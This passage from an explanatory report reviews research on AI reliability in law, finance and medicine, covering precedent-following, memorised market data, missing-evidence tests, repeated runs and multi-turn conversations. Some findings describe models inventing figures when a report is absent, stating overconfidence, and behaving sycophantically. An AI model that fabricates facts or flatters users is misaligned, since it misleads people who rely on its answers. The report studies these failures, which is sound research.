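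The researchers also repeated all 100 GPT-4o runs with the same random seeds, which should have reproduced the same answers. 24 of the outcomes changed, but the overall effects of precedent and sympathy stayed about the same.

Newer models seem to follow precedent more closely. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect of sympathy, and its rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, close to the 58 points expected of a model that followed the precedent in every run. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, favoured the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4.1 did so at one temperature but not at another, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one temperature.

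Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. This doesn't fit their description of the experiment, in which those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full.

### Is it good to ignore sympathy?

It can be argued that this is reliability, because a man's good works after a war don't change whether he helped to commit crimes during it, and two defendants who did the same thing should get the same verdict. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a party who lost because of it would have had nothing to appeal against. Posner and Saran also cite a study of bail in New York, where, by law, judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted this risk better than the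 judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, would call the same behaviour a failure of judgment. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who bends a rule may prevent a result that nobody wanted. Posner and Saran lean towards this view, mainly because GPT-4o decided as the law students did. They argue that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, the students would be too.

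This argument overlooks that students could be better at applying a precedent to a written file and still be worse at everything else a judge does. The judges' decisions aren't clear evidence of wisdom either, since the judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal (86%) than when it favoured upholding (65%). There were only about eight judges per version, so chance may explain this difference and part of the sympathy effect.

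Another of Posner and Saran's tests gives stronger evidence of a failure. They told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, but sympathy still had no effect, and the model stopped responding to precedent. In most US states, judges deciding on bail must weigh several factors about the defendant, so a model that couldn't respond to personal circumstances would misapply the law there. Ignoring sympathy counts as reliability only if the model can also consider it when the law requires.

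### Exceptions, jurisdiction and changes in the law

Posner and Saran's second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) changed which state's law applied when a passenger sued a driver after a car accident. Kansas limits damages for harms such as pain, while Nebraska doesn't, and whether a limit applies depends partly on where the passenger sues. GPT-5 followed the law in every run. The law had no measurable influence on the 61 judges who had decided the same case, and University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges sometimes made factual or legal errors. The experiment is better evidence of correctness than the war crimes appeal because the rules led to one answer, but it covers only one accident and a few states.

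One fact can also reverse the outcome when a rule has exceptions. Suppose a lease makes the tenant pay for damage unless it was accidental, but the tenant must pay even for accidental damage if they took more than a week to report it. A tenant who reports an accident on day three owes nothing, but one who reports it on day ten has to pay. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 225 scenarios with rules from UK immigration, construction insurance and an invented statute on spacecraft. The prompts included the rules.

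In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers ran the seven failures ten more times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. In every error, the model rejected an applicant who qualified. A prompt that warned the model about the problem reduced these errors from seven to four, but also led the model to accept 20 applicants who didn't qualify.

By April, the error rate on the spacecraft scenarios had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, or one scenario in 68, under the same model name. This suggests that a test result can go out of date without notice, and it makes the paper poor evidence that current models can't handle nested exceptions. The changes involve only a handful of scenarios, however. GPT-5.4 improved from 96.6% to 100% on the insurance rules by getting two more scenarios right.

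Another reason for caution is that Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, whose rule-based system the paper recommends. That system scored 100%, but it was running the same formal rules that defined the right answers. In 20 further scenarios, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort matched the system's score, and three other model configurations all missed the same case. Simpson and colleagues also withdrew an earlier finding, about how a model's reasoning effort affected its answers, after it failed to replicate.

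*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) describes a related test, which adds discrepancies to contracts so that a reviewer who would have approved the original should object to the altered version.

Law also changes over time, as it did on the issue in the war crimes appeal. The tribunal's appeals chamber treated "specific direction" as necessary in 2004, overturned a conviction on that basis in 2013, and rejected the requirement in 2014. A model that had learned mainly from older text could confidently state the wrong rule. Posner and Saran supplied a precedent in the prompt, so their experiment tested whether a model applies the law it receives and did not test its knowledge of current law.

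Changes in the law also complicate the scoring in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, in which models were told to rely on their own knowledge. The Colorado question comes from a 1994 decision but includes no date. If a model applied a later ruling, its answer could be correct under current law but differ from the court's.

An experimenter could test for outdated knowledge by asking about a recently amended rule with and without the amendment in the prompt. If the model is wrong only when the amendment is left out, looking up the current law should solve the problem. If it is still wrong when the prompt includes the amendment, a lawyer can't fix the answer by pasting in the new statute.

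## Experiments with financial questions

A model may get the law wrong because its training data is out of date. In tests of financial forecasting, the more common problem is that the training data already includes the outcomes the model is asked to predict. Few researchers can wait years to find out whether a forecasting method works, so they usually run a backtest, in which they apply the method to past data and calculate how it would have performed. But a model's training data covers much of that past. A model trained on both a headline about a company and the next day's report on its shares may recall what happened to the shares instead of predicting it. Economists call this lookahead bias.

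### Models that remember the market

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic figures. Their basic test gave the model only the name of the figure and a date. For dates before October 2023, when the model's training data ends, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for GDP growth. For later dates, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.95 percentage points.

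The researchers instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%, but the instruction did not work. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the later quarters covered by its training data. Its accuracy fell to 40% after the training data ends, but that period had only about five quarters, so the model probably got two of them right. The 98.0% is better evidence that the model was still using what it had learned about the years after 2010, because nobody forecasts growth that accurately.

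Another remedy is to disguise the company. The researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. From one text about production delays and design centres, GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. These companies are among the most written about in the world, so disguise may work better for obscure ones. But a model that fails to name a company may still have memorised information about it, and the text might also trigger what the model learned about how the industry fared that year.

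Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure how well a model forecasts periods covered by its training data, because a right answer might come from analysis or memory, and a wrong one might come from poor analysis or from a model that knows the outcome but is imitating a forecaster of the time. This is a good argument against accepting any backtest without further checks, but researchers can still estimate how much memory contributes if they measure recall separately.

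Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure recall by giving Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, but no news, and asking whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and recall is the combined probability it gives to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan and its shares soared, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Average recall falls almost to zero in the year after the training data ends.

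The researchers then had the model predict returns from headlines. A one-step improvement in its reading of a headline, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. This effect was about a third larger where recall was one standard deviation stronger. Memory may not explain all of the difference, because models remember heavily reported days, when headlines may matter more anyway. The effect of recall disappeared in 2024, as the researchers predicted, but recall was so low that year that there was little to compare. More convincingly, the model's answers to the question without a headline predicted returns on their own.

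Recalling a small share of past outcomes can produce a large return. Suppose a strategy stakes $10,000 on each of 100 trades, gaining $200 when the model picks the right direction and losing $200 when it picks the wrong one. The model has no forecasting skill but recalls the outcomes of 20 trades. It gets those 20 right and 40 of the other 80 by chance. With 60 wins and 40 losses, the strategy makes $4,000, or 40% of the stake. On new data, the same model would win about half its trades and roughly break even.

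### Trading before and after the cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for this drop in five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o. They compared the agents' total returns in six months of 2021, which the model's training data covers, with those in six months of 2024, which it doesn't. The returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period, although the market rose by about 13% in both.

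The paper describes this as a collapse to "a statistical zero", which the percentages don't support. An agent whose return fell by 65% from 40% in the backtest would still make 14%, slightly more than the market. The fall could also have causes other than memory, such as developers tuning their agents to earlier markets.

In a second test, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing news or replacing real prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is weaker evidence that the agents rely on memorized history than the researchers claim, because nobody established that each alteration should have changed the trade. A third experiment isolates memory better. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on market data from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on six months from that period. Its accuracy on those months rose from 52% to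 72%, while its accuracy on data it hadn't seen fell by about a fifth.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined how the choice of stocks and dates can also make results look too good. Two of the best-known agents, FinMem and FinAgent, built their reputations on tests of five or six stocks over six months. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla was 62%, but when the researchers reran the agent on the same dates, it gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. The rerun could not match the original study exactly, because that study had left out details such as trading costs.

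The FINSABER test covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. Leaving those out would create survivorship bias, because today's famous companies are past winners. With five stocks picked at random for each period, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. On stocks that had recently been rising, FinAgent earned 14.0%, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but it took far more risk for each point of return. Neither agent showed a statistically significant gain beyond what its exposure to the market would explain.

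FINSABER doesn't remove the effect of memory, since GPT-4o's training data covers nearly all of those 20 years. This should have helped the agents, but they still lost to a strategy that needs no model. The claim that memory produces spectacular backtests may still hold despite this result, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's recall is best for prominent stocks and recent years, and FINSABER includes many obscure companies and older dates. Memory and a favourable choice of stocks probably both contributed to the early successes, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

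The surest way to rule out memorized answers is to ask about figures that don't exist yet. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale, although ChatGPT's simulated forecasts for past dates were about as good as those from standard methods. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) turns this approach into a continuing test where models estimate economic indicators before their official release. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, adds that researchers can manage leakage by choosing a model with a guarantee about what its training data contains.

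### Damaged documents and missing evidence

Much financial work involves finding answers in documents, and those answers don't depend on what the market does next. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when the question or the document is defective. Their benchmark, FailSafeQA, has 220 questions about US companies' annual reports. Each question has five versions: the original, one with spelling mistakes, one with words missing, one in lay language, and one that pairs the original question with a report containing the kind of errors that scanning introduces. In the lay version, for example, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" becomes "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" These changes are irrelevant, so the model should still answer.

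In two further versions, which are relevant changes, it should decline because the report is missing or belongs to another company.

OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of 24 models at answering. It gave an acceptable answer to 98% of the original questions and to all five versions of 90% of them. But when the evidence was absent, it made something up 41% of the time. Palmyra-Fin, a model built for finance, answered all five versions of only 83% of questions but declined in 80% of the cases where it should have. Every model was better at answering than at declining, and most handled a missing report worse than a wrong one. They were also more likely to invent facts when the user asked for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, than when the user asked a question.

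Kamble and colleagues combine the two abilities in one score, a weighted average that is low if either ability is poor. With equal weights, Palmyra-Fin gets about 0.81 and o3-mini about 0.71. Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, the company that makes Palmyra-Fin. The ranking also depends on the weights. A firm whose software checks that every upload has succeeded might reasonably prefer o3-mini, but for an analyst who pastes in files by hand, an invented revenue figure is much worse than a request to upload the report again.

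A model also failed if it answered from general knowledge when the evidence was missing, even if its answer was true, so some of the failures may have been harmless. Still, a user who has uploaded a report will assume that the answer comes from it. FailSafeQA doesn't test reports with only one page missing, which would probably be harder because the document would look complete. All 24 models date from early 2025 or before.

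### Preferences that survive contrary evidence

When a document supports more than one conclusion, an analyst has to weigh the evidence, and a model's existing preferences may affect how it does this. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling the shares of 427 large US companies. Each argument predicted a 5% rise or a 5% fall. The models chose to buy or sell ten times per company, with the arguments in random order. The preference score runs from 0, for five decisions each way, to 1, for ten identical decisions.

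Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, so it nearly always made the same choice about a given company even though the evidence was balanced. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, where tossing a coin would give an average of about 0.25, so its preferences were fairly weak. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest.

Lee and colleagues conclude that most models prefer large companies. The score alone can't show this because it ignores direction, so a model that always sold large companies would score as high as one that always bought them. The score does show that some models are more consistent about whether to buy or sell large companies, probably because their training data contains more about them.

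The researchers then made the evidence uneven, for example by giving three arguments against a model's preferred choice and two for it, or by predicting a possible fall of 10% and a possible rise of 5%. They report that models often kept their original choice. An analyst who knew a company well might reasonably do the same when faced with only one extra argument. But a fund that wants a model to apply the fund's own view of the market needs the model to give weight to the evidence in the prompt. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites later findings that models' choices between two investments vary with the order of the options, and that models favour particular financial products. It tests whether developers can adjust such a preference by changing a single neuron, one small unit of the model's internal calculations.

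Advice can also shift with the client or with the description of the risk. Zhang and colleagues' finding that describing a choice in terms of losses makes models more cautious applies directly to investments. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers some reassurance about flattery. Across 30 decision tasks, few of them about finance, advice from a model generally brought people's choices closer together, because its information outweighed its tendency to agree with them. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. Of the 249 experts who answered the paper's survey, 85% had correctly predicted that the model would be sycophantic.

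### Models compared with economists

Economic policy questions often have no answer key except economists' opinions. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 statements about trade, taxes, banking and similar subjects from a long-running survey that asks leading academic economists whether they agree with each statement. They counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the economists' most common response on a five-point scale.

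Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the economist panel's most common response 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.9%. Grok 4.1 came last with 45.2%. Individual economists matched their own panel's most common response only 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models matched it more often than a typical member did. These models' answers are therefore good summaries of professional opinion, but that doesn't make the models better economists, because a dissenting expert may be right.

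The models did worse on statements that divided the economists. Gürdal and Torul interpret this as a failure on the questions where advice is most valuable, but the scoring explains part of it. If 35% of a panel agree, 33% are uncertain and 32% disagree, a model that chooses "uncertain" is marked wrong, even though that answer describes the panel's opinion fairly well.

The researchers tested whether two older models relied on memory by comparing their errors on statements from just before and just after their training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no significant change. Dependence on memory therefore seems to vary between models, but two models from 2024 are weak evidence.

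Stated confidence was a poor guide for several models. Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate but rated its confidence at 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the economists. It answered "uncertain" less than 1% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so about a third of the time. Thirteen of the models did better than the economists on a standard measure of calibration, but this measure penalises economists who confidently hold a minority view.

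Asking a second model is also less useful than asking a second economist. Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Models agreed more partly because they almost never chose "strongly agree", which left them fewer ways to differ. But their answers were also more closely correlated (0.65, compared with 0.37 for economists), which their rare use of that option can't easily explain.

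The models answered each question once, with one prompt and reasoning modes mostly off, so the study can't show whether they would have changed their answers if challenged.

*EconCausal* (2025) compared three economists with a range of models on questions about the direction of economic effects. On one task, the economists and the closed models scored about the same overall, at 70.0% and 68.9%. On the items with a "sign mismatch", where the effect runs in a different direction in the new context, the economists scored 47.2% and the closed models 36.3%. The models did much better than the economists on the other tasks. Each economist answered only ten questions per task, so none of these gaps is reliable, but the sign-mismatch result fits the pattern in the altered medical cases, where models often kept the familiar answer after the decisive facts had changed.

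### Which answers can be checked

The Finance Agent benchmark comes closer to a junior analyst's job than a CFA exam does. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) describes 537 questions that experts wrote and reviewed, in nine categories ranging from looking up a figure to building a financial model. The agent has to find the evidence itself. It can search the US regulator's database of company filings by keyword, company and date, and it must reach an answer that meets the benchmark's criteria within a fixed number of steps (*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

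In August 2025, even the best models struggled to get more than half of the questions right, and spending more than about a dollar per question brought little improvement. That result is too old to serve as an estimate for the models of late 2026. Newer scores are imprecise if they come from the 50 public cases alone, because a score of 50% on that many cases has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

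An advantage of these questions is that their answers can be checked today. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) lists several other tests built on company filings. FinanceBench has more than 10,000 questions that require a model to find and calculate figures, and SECQUE has 565 that also cover risk factors and analyst insights. Answers that depend more on judgment than on figures are harder to check, and a model's knowledge of later events can affect them more. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing, which a reader at the time might have considered optimistic but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash might not.

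| Task | What settles the answer | Is past data a fair test? |
|---|---|---|
| Find last year's revenue in a filing | The filing | Usually |
| Calculate a debt ratio | The filing and arithmetic | Usually |
| Pick out a company's most important risks | Expert judgment | No, because the model may know which risks came true |
| Forecast next quarter's inflation | The official figure, once published | Only for dates after the training data ends |
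| Decide whether to buy a share | Later prices, over many decisions | Only for dates after the training data ends |

Later prices are weak evidence of whether a single recommendation was sound, because luck can make a careless recommendation profitable or a careful one unprofitable. A model that predicted the direction of prices correctly 55% of the time would be valuable to a fund, but it would take about 400 independent predictions to distinguish that record clearly from luck. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so 400 predictions made in the same month provide much less evidence than 400 independent ones. By the time enough predictions can be checked, the developer may have replaced the model.

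## Repeated runs, long conversations and multi-step work

Even if the model hasn't changed, a client who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. One reason is the random sampling of tokens, but answers often still differ at a temperature of zero, when the program always takes the most probable token.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its probabilities from a very large number of such sums.

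*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering article from Thinking Machines, explains that servers process requests in batches and that the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. The answer a patient gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

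To show the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that kept the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, such software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The problem persists, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the variation affects final answers as well as wording.

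Rewording a correct answer from one run to the next does no harm. A model's conclusion is more likely to change when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 52 invented cases that included examination findings and test results. Both models always repeated their diagnosis when the case was identical, even in the ordinary chat interface. But when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave GPT-4o evenly balanced legal appeals, it changed which side it said should win in 43% of them.

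Subedi attributes the perfect repetition to the models' "deterministic nature", but a better explanation is that the cases were clear-cut. The same models changed 30% and 40% of their diagnoses when he added irrelevant details, and repeating the cases alone would not have revealed this sensitivity.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary when they have to take actions as well as answer questions. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or code, often over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. An earlier check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Neither set tests medicine, law or investment work.

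Each agent attempted every task five times with identical instructions, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, imitating the abbreviations and typing errors of real users. In other runs, they gave tools a 20% chance of failing, for instance by timing out, or changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

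Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the agent solves in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes in five score 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, so an agent that never solves a task gets the maximum consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same outcome.

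Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Because the formula compares averages, an agent that solved a different 80% of the tasks after rewording would still get a perfect score.

For calibration, the researchers group the tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

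calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|

Here n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and solves 75% of them. On another 40 tasks, it is 60% confident and solves half. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.15 and 0.10, so the score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.87.

### Two years of progress

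Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and very little on GAIA. Calibration and compliance with rules, such as checking a customer's identity, improved more. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The overall score probably understates the progress users would notice. It averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Most models already handled failing tools and changed formats well, so two of the three parts of robustness had little room to improve. Two-thirds of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which matters for auditing and budgeting but not to a customer waiting for a refund.

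However, outcome consistency was also low, and smaller models often scored as well on it as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The scoring formula may also contribute, since it gives 1 to a weak model that always fails a task but 0.36 to a stronger model that solves it four times out of five.

Models varied widely in how sensitive they were to rewording, and they were more sensitive on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few actions to choose from, whereas a research agent may start the wrong search and build on what it finds. Some of the rewordings also changed the task. In one GAIA question, the model has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the city.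 But all the models received the same rewordings, so these changes don't explain why some coped much better than others.

Confidence ratings remained a poor guide on the airline tasks. Every model was overconfident, and for most of them, handing the least confident cases to a person would have worked no better than choosing cases at random. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026.

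### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers sometimes report how often a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts only tasks on which all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. The table shows three imaginary agents that each succeed in 80% of single runs.

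| Pattern of success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 99.97% | 33% |
| 60% of tasks always succeed, the rest half the time | 99% | 61% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 80% | 80% |

At least one success in five runs is enough for someone who can easily recognise the correct answer, such as an analyst who can compare five revenue figures with the company's filing. A patient who gets one answer and can't check it has an 80% chance that it is correct, which is the single-run rate. A hospital that wants five patients with the same symptoms to get the same correct advice needs all five runs to succeed, and the last column gives that rate. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so every time, so the rates for succeeding at least once and succeeding every time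 differ for real models as well.

### Would more capable models make this redundant?

Separate measures of reliability are needed while models still make mistakes, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would not need them, since it would always be consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they say that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

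The reply is right, but the objection is stronger for some measures than for others. High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be across repeated runs. If it succeeds in 95% of all runs, its outcome consistency can't be below (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, however its failures are spread. But high accuracy on the original questions doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on reworded ones. Models that scored above 90% on medical exam questions still lost many points when researchers altered the questions.

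Consistency may also be undesirable for some tasks. Someone who asks for ideas five times may prefer five different answers to five identical ones. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose.

### Information that arrives in pieces

Patients and clients rarely give all the relevant facts in their first message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when the facts arrive one at a time. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs, making 20 an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies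 the numbers over several messages.

Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when the facts came in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.3% to 43.8% on database queries and from 90.2% to 64.3% on arithmetic. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, so splitting the facts had lost little information.

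The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less predictable. Scores on a model's better runs, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The models could often still solve the problem, but their results varied greatly from run to run.

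Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own mistaken answers. Reasoning models did no better. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions. Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the full instruction came at once, but the gap stayed at around 30 points when the instruction was split across a conversation.

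Restating all the facts in a final message helped most. GPT-4o scored 93.0% with full instructions and 59.1% with split ones. The final restatement raised its score to 76.6%, recovering about half of the loss.

Laban and colleagues think that models probably do worse in real conversations, because real users leave things out and change their minds. But real users can also tell a model that it has assumed something false, which the simulated user couldn't do because it only revealed the next fact. The models also had no warning that more information was coming. The loss in real use could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured. None of the six tasks involved giving medical, legal or financial advice.

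Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a fall of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder says the new fall was measured against the single-message list. Measured that way, the original fall would have been about 36%.

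*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by between 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions but lost more than Luna, so the model that does best in a single-message test isn't always the one whose score falls least in conversation.

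Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the drop in scores, by replacing them with the word "Acknowledged" and generating the last answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, compared with an average loss of about 0.19 from splitting the instructions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling other software but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because the replacement also removed a useful draft. Deleting a model's earlier replies is therefore not a safe fix for every task.

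Scores also fall during medical conversations, though this may be partly because the later questions are harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, which are new questions rather than parts of the first one. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that looking up documents improved answers, but that models still did worse on average when the question arrived over several turns. This matters for legal and financial products that search a library before they answer.

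Some results are much steadier. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants still use earlier evidence correctly as a conversation grows and after software condenses it. GPT-5 was nearly stable, with 76 of 100 cases correct at all three stages. Open models generally declined more.

Models can also handle long, complicated material when they receive it all at once. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 appraised 24 research papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer, receiving each paper whole with a detailed questionnaire. Its answers agreed with specialists' answers about as well as the specialists agreed with one another. Models were weaker at judging a study's methods and spotting contradictions within a paper, and the experiment covered only one virus and one cancer.

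### Errors that carry over

The same difficulty can arise when an agent works without a user. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which the model's text becomes an action, such as a database search, and the result becomes part of the input for the next step. Given the same complaint, a customer service agent might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another and pass the case to a person in a third. Each choice leads to different information, which affects later choices. Fixing the random draws doesn't guarantee that a run can be repeated, because a database or web page the agent uses may have changed in the meantime.

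Even a low error rate per step can make an error likely over a long task. Suppose an agent keeps a company's books for a year and makes 20 entries a month that require judgment. If it has a 99% chance of getting each one right and its errors are independent, the chance of a year without errors is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is about 79%.

The formula assumes that no errors are corrected, so its result is too low for an agent that checks its work. A check that found and fixed nine in ten errors would raise the chance from 9% to 79%, the same gain as making a tenth as many errors. The formula also treats errors as independent, but in bookkeeping one error often leads to others. If the agent records a loan as income in January, it overstates that month's profit, and the balance sheet shows too little debt in every month that follows. The agent may then treat the January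 entry as a precedent and record the next loan the same way.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy fell on the harder GAIA tasks, which require more steps, and that the cost of a run usually became less predictable. Outcome consistency followed no single pattern, and some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

This is also why running a long task twice and comparing the results is an incomplete check. It would reveal a payment that the agent recorded in one run and missed in the other, but not a loan that it recorded as income both times. The cash balance would still match the bank statement, so someone would have to read the loan agreement to find the error.

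## Whether the expert-sounding explanation produces the answer

An error that a model makes in every run, such as the misrecorded loan, might still show in its written reasons. Reading those reasons helps only if they are faithful, meaning that they produced the answer. Some researchers think models only imitate how experts sound, and so doubt that the reasons are ever faithful.

### The imitation argument

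Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that readers credit a model with judgment it never exercised. Models learn from text what expert judgment sounds like, and people treat fluency and confidence as signs of competence. In a mock trial that the paper cites, jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. They call the condition in which plausible language takes the place of weighing evidence "epistemia". In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body.

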